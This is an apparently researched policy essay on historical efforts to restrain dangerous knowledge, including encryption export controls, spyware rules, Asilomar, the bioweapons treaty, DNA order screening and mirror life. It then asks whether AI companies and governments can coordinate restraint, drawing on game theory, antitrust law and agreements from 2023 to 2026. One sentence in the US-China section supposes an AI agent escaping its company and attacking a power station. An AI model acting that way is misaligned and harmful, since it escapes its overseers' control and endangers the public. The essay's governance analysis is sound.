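Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Between 1970 and 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The agency kept the work secret until 1997. American academics independently discovered the same methods and published them by 1977, so GCHQ had the ideas to itself for only four to six years.

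From 1981 the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, invited researchers to submit cryptography papers to it before publication, an approach similar to that of Breit's committee. Some did, but others saw no reason to, and cryptographers kept publishing.

The American government had more power over products, because it classed encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that tests a million keys a second would need about 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but about 10<sup>25</sup> years to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 computers broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

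By then anyone could get much stronger encryption for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, had given away PGP, a program that encrypts email and files. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. As with an open-weight AI model, nobody could recall the copies. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so his supporters also published the program's code on paper, took it to Europe and scanned it back into computers.

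In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted telephone makers to install the Clipper chip, which used strong encryption but let the government decrypt calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data that police needed to find the right key. Hardly anyone except the government bought Clipper telephones, since buyers could get encryption to which the government held no key.

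The export rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. A judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, which the American constitution protects, and an appeal court agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling never became a firm precedent. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could then export ordinary encryption products with keys of any length after a single review, and programmers could publish their code if they notified the government.

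Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales because of US export controls on encryption. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls were increasingly protecting foreign competitors.

The controls seem to have delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, though people often cite this history as proof that controls on software fail. They did fail to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, because a criminal or a foreign government could use PGP from 1991. But most people used whatever came with their browser, and outside the United States that was usually the weaker 40-bit version. Many Americans had it too, because the stronger version was more trouble to download.

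The delay is hard to measure. The share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections did not reach half until 2017, which was 17 years after the government relaxed the rules. Website owners had also avoided encryption because it cost money and slowed their computers. The controls can explain some of the slow adoption in the 1990s but little of it after that.

The weakened versions caused problems long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an eavesdropper tricked browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. About a third of the secure websites they scanned still accepted these keys, and breaking a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

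The controls weakened security most for people who never thought about encryption, and least for the small number with a strong reason to hide. A government that fears terrorists wants nearly the opposite. The controls may still have been worthwhile for the NSA, because they let it read ordinary foreign traffic for longer.

### Intrusion software and spyware

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters in Egypt found documents offering the country's security service a European company's software for secretly taking over computers and phones. Britain and France then proposed controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that replaced CoCom. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software" to their lists. They defined the term broadly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to extract data or change how the device works. The controls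 covered the systems that make, deliver or operate such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected because they do many of the same things as attackers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, then sends the code to the company that must fix it, which may be in another country. When the American government published a draft of its rules in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it found the export rules too complicated to follow.

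The American government withdrew its draft and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt people who exchange information to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States brought in its own version in 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to the control. The revision shows that a supplier group can correct a bad definition, but only if every member agrees again.

Export licensing still let governments approve sales. Emails published by hackers in 2015 showed that Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, had sold to Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy had given the company a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies similar rules. Its defence ministry approved exports by NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the phone spyware Pegasus, and Israeli governments reportedly used those exports to win diplomatic favours.

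Direct pressure on particular companies had more effect. In 2021 the United States restricted American exports to NSO, which then struggled to pay its debts. FinFisher, a German spyware maker, went bankrupt in 2022 while prosecutors investigated whether it had exported to Turkey without a licence.

In 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools. Israel did not take part in the launch. The next year more than twenty countries endorsed a voluntary code. They promised to use such tools lawfully and with oversight, and to consider export controls and penalties for companies that sell them irresponsibly.

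There is little sign that the spyware market has shrunk. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, had identified 435 companies, investors and people in the trade across 42 countries by 2024, and 561 across 46 countries a year later. Some of the increase comes from businesses that the researchers had previously missed. But companies under pressure have also changed their names, moved or found new owners. In 2025, for example, a group of American investors bought control of NSO.

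Spyware is easier to control than PGP in one respect. Its customers pay for a service that needs constant updates, so a government can find the seller and cut off its money. But governments are also the main customers, and those that write the rules often want spyware for their own police and spies.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put off the experiment.

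In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

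The precautions included laboratories with filtered air and, more unusually, bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it paid.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of their leaders knew each other. They expected to wait months, and since their rivals were waiting too, nobody lost a discovery by complying. After the pause, scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing NIH grants. With the weakened bacteria, biologists could still do nearly all the research they wanted.

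It is much less clear whether the pause prevented any harm. Researchers found most of the experiments safer than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Critics also complain that the scientists decided for themselves which risks to discuss. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors.

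The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then violated it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug organisation that hid much of a weapons programme eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Soviet biologists had attended Asilomar, and Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance, but the programme went on to breed resistant strains of plague and anthrax.

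In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The authorities said that the victims had eaten bad meat, but researchers later mapped the cases and found that they lay along a line downwind of a military plant (*Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, Hindustan Times). Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but could not prove it. They learned its full size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and said he was ending it.

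The treaty may have discouraged other countries, and very few have had serious biological weapons programmes since. But it provides no good way to check whether countries are complying. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a government can destroy the evidence in hours. Countries negotiated for years over a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

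### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which builds it from chemicals to match a sequence on a computer. The company can check the order and the customer before shipping. The order is therefore one of the few points where someone can stop a dangerous sequence from becoming physical DNA.

In 2002 scientists in New York State made poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA that anyone could buy. Four years later a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless because it was only 78 letters of a 185,000-letter genome, but the sale embarrassed the industry. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how seven companies formed a consortium that summer, hoping to prevent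 misuse and to head off badly written laws. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 the gene synthesis industry nearly split over screening standards. A group of German companies wanted human experts to examine any order that resembled something dangerous. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed automatically checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. The automatic check would be faster and cheaper but would miss more. After critics attacked it, the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months. That November they and three other manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen both orders and customers.

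The IGSC has said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. They include large Chinese companies such as BGI, although China has no national rules on screening (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). But a buyer who wants to avoid screening can try companies outside the IGSC. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says about 34% of the world's providers are in China and warns that one lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone.

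Companies also have a reason to screen as little as possible. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that screening costs companies money and may lose them customers to faster rivals, and that outsiders have no agreed way to verify that a company screens at all.

Tests have found large gaps in screening. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. In October 2025 another study reported that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins. The researchers did not show that these proteins would be dangerous, and Hindustan Times says that screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared. Such gaps are easier to fix than a software leak, because the screening runs on the seller's computers.

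### The rules on DNA orders in 2026

The American government issued only voluntary guidance until 2024, when it told scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days. More than 400 days later the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Its main requirements take full effect in October 2027:

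- Suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

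NIST will also send suppliers test orders to see whether they catch them, which would replace the companies' own assurances with evidence.

The policy applies only through federal funding, so it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that an attacker could split an order into short fragments and buy them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule covers only new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. NIST also has a great deal of work to do without a guaranteed budget.

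Other countries have done less. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Union is considering a law that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over an argument about genetically modified organisms.

A bipartisan bill in the US Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules on DNA synthesis. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill into a law that also covers private buyers. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could cover about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there.

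The proposal has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. The proposal would cost the AI companies little, because DNA companies would bear most of the expense. DNA companies that already screen would benefit if their cheaper rivals had to do the same.

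Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that show how much screening might achieve. They want more than 80% of providers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screen, and nine in ten of those catch a particular order, a buyer who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. After three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Screening works much better if suppliers report refused orders to the police, because the buyer then has to succeed before somebody investigates. This explains another of the paper's targets, which is to keep attackers from finding out which companies are lax.

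### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed form of amino acids and their DNA from the right-handed form of its sugar. Chemists can already make small mirror-image molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few biologists hoped eventually to build a mirror bacterium.

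In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could feed itself outside the laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group thought that building one was at least a decade away, and asked funders not to pay for attempts unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

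The call has held so far, and no laboratory has announced that it is ignoring it. That is weak evidence, because nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium. The harder question is whether to restrict earlier steps. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would let chemists make long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror cell. Some researchers want to stop well before that point, while others fear losing useful medicines to a danger that remains theoretical.

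### What the successes share

The attempts that worked best had few people to persuade, a funder or editor who could enforce the agreement, an acceptable substitute and a foreseeable end. The entries below are judgements.

| | Few practitioners | Funders or gatekeepers wanted restraint | Cheap alternative | Temporary | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Not in every country | Private exchange of papers | Yes, but with no set end | Failed within weeks |
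| Fission in America, 1940 | Yes | Yes, the journals | Private exchange, with credit later | Yes, for the war | Held until 1945 |
| Encryption | No | No, apart from governments | No | No | Slowed everyday use only |
| Spyware | Fairly few sellers | No, governments buy it | No | No | Hurt some companies |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Weakened bacteria | Yes | Held |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No, the state paid for them | No | No | The state broke the treaty |
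| DNA screening | Fairly few companies | Increasingly | Honest buyers still get their DNA | No | Partial, with gaps |
| Mirror life | Yes | So far | Mirror molecules | No | Not yet tested |

An attempt to hold back knowledge can fail even when few people have it. In the spring of 1939 only two groups knew how to measure the neutrons released by fission, yet one refusal defeated the plan to withhold their results. By the summer of 1940 there were more people to persuade, but journals could hold back a paper even if its author objected.

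A common funder helps only if it wants restraint. The NIH made the biologists it funded follow the Asilomar guidelines because it didn't want the dangerous experiments done. The Soviet state had far more power over its scientists and used that power to make them build weapons. A coalition that includes the main funders therefore has great power over individual researchers but very little protection against its own members.

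How well the substitute met users' needs seems to explain much of the difference between encryption and recombinant DNA. Biologists could do nearly everything they needed with a weakened bacterium, but customers wanted only security from encryption, and the weakened version didn't provide it. DNA screening has lasted for similar reasons, since honest customers still get what they ordered after a delay and some questions.

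None of these attempts has kept knowledge secret for good. The mirror life call has a similar aim, that nobody build the bacterium unless new evidence shows it is safe. This restriction has no end date, but it may hold until the work becomes cheap, because the project would be expensive and has no obvious buyer.

This comparison covers eight cases and leaves out any secret that is still hidden. GCHQ's early work on encryption became public only because the agency chose to reveal it.

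## Whether AI coalitions can bring in the members they need and keep them

The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 lost little by waiting, because their rivals were waiting too. An AI company that holds back a model cannot count on its competitors to do the same, and if one carries on, the company may lose customers and investors. The public may be no safer, because a single company can release a dangerous capability that all the others have held back.

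### Two reasons to race

Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem. Suppose two companies each choose whether to hold back or race, and both value the four possible outcomes as follows.

| A company's choice | Its rival's choice | Value in a prisoner's dilemma | Value in an assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
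| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't solve this, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

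In the assurance game, a company would rather be safe alongside its rival than win alone, so it races only if it expects the rival to race. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the company's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half.

A coalition facing a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties. With these numbers, a company gains 1 by racing, so a certain penalty would have to exceed 1. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10. In an assurance game, inspection may be enough by itself, because companies that can see each other holding back have no reason to race. But it is harder for companies in a large group to be confident that everyone will hold back. If one racer spoils the result for everyone, a company with four rivals has to be about 84% sure that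 each will hold back, and a company with 19 rivals about 96% sure, assuming rivals decide independently.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Companies in an assurance game would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to, since it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

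The companies may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. One that thinks it unlikely will want to race whatever the others do, and a more worried rival that expects this will race too. So a coalition probably needs some penalties even if most of its members are sincere.

Inspection can also do harm, depending on what it reveals to rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could improve their chances of winning a race by skimping on safety. The danger grew with the number of teams and with how much they knew about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is narrowly behind has more reason to take risks. An inspector's report that a company is keeping its promises makes others less likely to race, but a report that it is speeding up may make them more likely to.

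In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to study its internal data. The public has good reason to want that figure, but Anthropic's rivals can read it too.

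### One release is enough

Suppose each of *n* developers has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous capability in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them releases one that year is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 77% for five developers and 36% for 20. Over five years, it falls to 28% for five developers and to less than 1% for 20.

It is unrealistic to assume that developers decide independently, because they read the same research, obey some of the same laws and watch their competitors. When their decisions tend to go together, more years have several releases and more have none, so the calculation usually overstates the risk of at least one release in a year. If all the developers always act alike, the chance of a year without any release rises to 95%.

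The estimated chance of a year without a release could also be too high. A dangerous open model may attract the most attention when no other developer releases one, so one developer's restraint could tempt another to release. If each developer had a 5% chance of releasing in a given year, and no two ever released in the same year, the chance of a year without a release would be 75% with five developers and zero with 20.

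The developers will also differ in how careful they are. Suppose that four of the five each have a 1% chance of a release and the fifth has a 21% chance. The average is still 5%, and the chance of a safe year is almost unchanged at 76%. If the coalition eliminated the risk from its four careful members, that chance would rise only to 79%. Persuading the fifth developer to match the others' 1% would instead raise it to 95%. A coalition of the most responsible companies may therefore improve safety very little.

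### What companies have promised each other

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models' weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had complied. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights.

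A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well without publishing how, but its rivals couldn't tell it apart from a company that did nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore found a lack of assurance even among companies whose security may have been good.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members work together on testing methods, and in 2025 they agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models and about threats. This helps each member defend itself, but the Forum does not limit what its members build.

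The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, promised to define which risks would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Four more joined later. The companies were supposed to publish their policies by February 2025, but by the end of that year METR had counted only 12 companies with such a policy.

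In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing full safety results at the time. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Companies have also made their policies conditional on what others do. OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

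This is reasonable in an assurance game, because a company that stops alone gives up its position without making anyone much safer. But if every company follows the same rule, only a clear leader will stop. Amodei himself says American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so clear leaders are rare.

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

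There is some evidence for this effect. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months, although government pressure may explain some of that. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. These practices are a small burden compared with a delay. A rival can copy them without losing its position, but it gives up the chance to overtake if it copies a delay.

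### What competition law allows

Companies that wanted to slow down together would also need legal advice, because the main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those to fix prices or restrict output. A pact to train fewer models, or to release them later, could look much like an agreement to restrict output. People who join such agreements can go to prison, and companies can owe victims three times the damage.

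A good motive does not excuse an agreement that illegally restricts competition. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled against the society, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Courts have reason to distrust cooperation in the name of the public good. In the 1960s the American government accused the large carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting guilt.

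Courts judge less obviously harmful agreements by weighing their effects on competition. AI companies can therefore usually exchange warnings about attacks, share safety research or develop a common test, as long as they don't use the test to exclude competitors. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the constitution protects their right to petition the government.

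Each company may also legally slow down by itself. Altman could therefore say that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, while Amodei wanted a waiver so that companies could agree on limits together. It is harder to judge whether a company may publicly offer to wait if its rivals do. Such an offer would help most in an assurance game, but American regulators have treated invitations to collude as illegal even when nobody accepts.

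Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president may have a quicker route under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether it would cover an agreement to produce less.

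### What governments have signed

Governments do not face these legal limits, but they have not promised much either. None of the agreements in this table carries a penalty.

| Agreement | Who joined | Main promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Identify shared risks and study them |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and trustworthy |
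| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperate voluntarily and spread AI's benefits |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Discuss risks and warn each other of serious incidents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six American companies | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
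| Paris call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Allow independent tests, report incidents and be able to shut models down |

The summits gained members as they moved away from safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the Paris meeting shifted from an exclusive focus on safety to AI adoption. Its statement attracted countries as different as Brazil, Japan and Rwanda, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. But in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson complained that the statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. She contrasts it with the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, where large companies made specific promises to have safety institutes test their models.

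The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. A coalition can also lose a member when an election changes that member's government. The United States had signed at Bletchley under President Biden but refused to sign in Paris, three weeks after President Trump returned to office.

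### A coalition without China

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories asked for a narrower group. According to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei told the leaders at a closed lunch that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and that China should be excluded. The source said he also wanted them to work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman publicly called for a broader international forum that would set accepted standards for testing. WGAU (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together.

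PYMNTS compares the proposed coalition to a NATO for AI. Such an alliance may hold a rival back, but it gives the rival no reason to restrain itself. The coalition would also need its members' trust, which the Trump administration had just damaged by cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. European governments were already worried that Washington had a "kill switch" for their AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, nevertheless agreed that the United States could lead on standards, according to PYMNTS.

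### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Its promises of internal controls and outside audits do not restrict output, so they should raise few antitrust problems.

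The accord's main strength is its membership, which includes most of the leading American developers and the company that designs their chips. Amodei says it recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. How much assurance it provides will depend on how independent the auditors are and whether competitors learn what the auditors find.

### The Paris call

The Paris call of 9 November brought governments and companies together as signatories to one text. Press reports disagree about who signed, partly because some of those who took part in the meeting did not. The Canadian prime minister's office gave a full list, which Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reproduces:

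- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil-society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The other five countries had already signed the September call for control of frontier AI, so France was the only new government. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting, as did the American Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of these countries is on the list. Global News, however, counts Japan among the supporters. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after the meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to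 monitoring models.

The companies' promises are more specific than those of most earlier agreements. Developers will publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also plan to collect test results in a standard format and publish them, leaving out anything sensitive. This could give companies some of the assurance that the White House commitments of 2023 failed to provide.

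The French announcement set no timetable and no sanctions, Libnanews reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some voluntary promises.

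### Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for incidents and hold the next exchange by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

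Even a vaguely defined channel between the United States and China could be useful. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks a Chinese power station, the Chinese government may think the United States ordered the attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But a warning comes after something has gone wrong, and neither country agreed to build anything more slowly.

As Xi left, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei's estimate is lower, at rarely more than six to 12 months between American companies and Chinese models, WPXI reports. Trump gave the lead as his reason for not sharing more with China, and a president who believes his country is far ahead also has less reason to bargain over limits.

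The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected more from the next meeting, in Shenzhen. He said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account,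 in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. The new understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It may still be useful, because neither country wants to start a war by accident and a statement of shared intent has some value in an assurance game. But it does not apply to the companies that train frontier models.

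### Britain's turn

In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI near the top of the agenda and has offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute. According to The National, his government hopes to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and Burnham planned to explain his ideas at the G20 summit in Florida in December 2026.

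The G20 has the advantage of already including both leading AI powers, but it works by consensus, so either can block a common text. Britain could avoid this by going ahead with only the willing countries, but it would then probably start with a group much like the signatories of the September and Paris calls, without the two governments that matter most.

Britain may find companies easier to attract. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to Buckingham Palace in December, when King Charles launched principles on AI and human dignity. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the drafters did not intend the principles to shape regulation.

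### Restraint without binding rules

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes hold back a model without a law or a coalition requiring it. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

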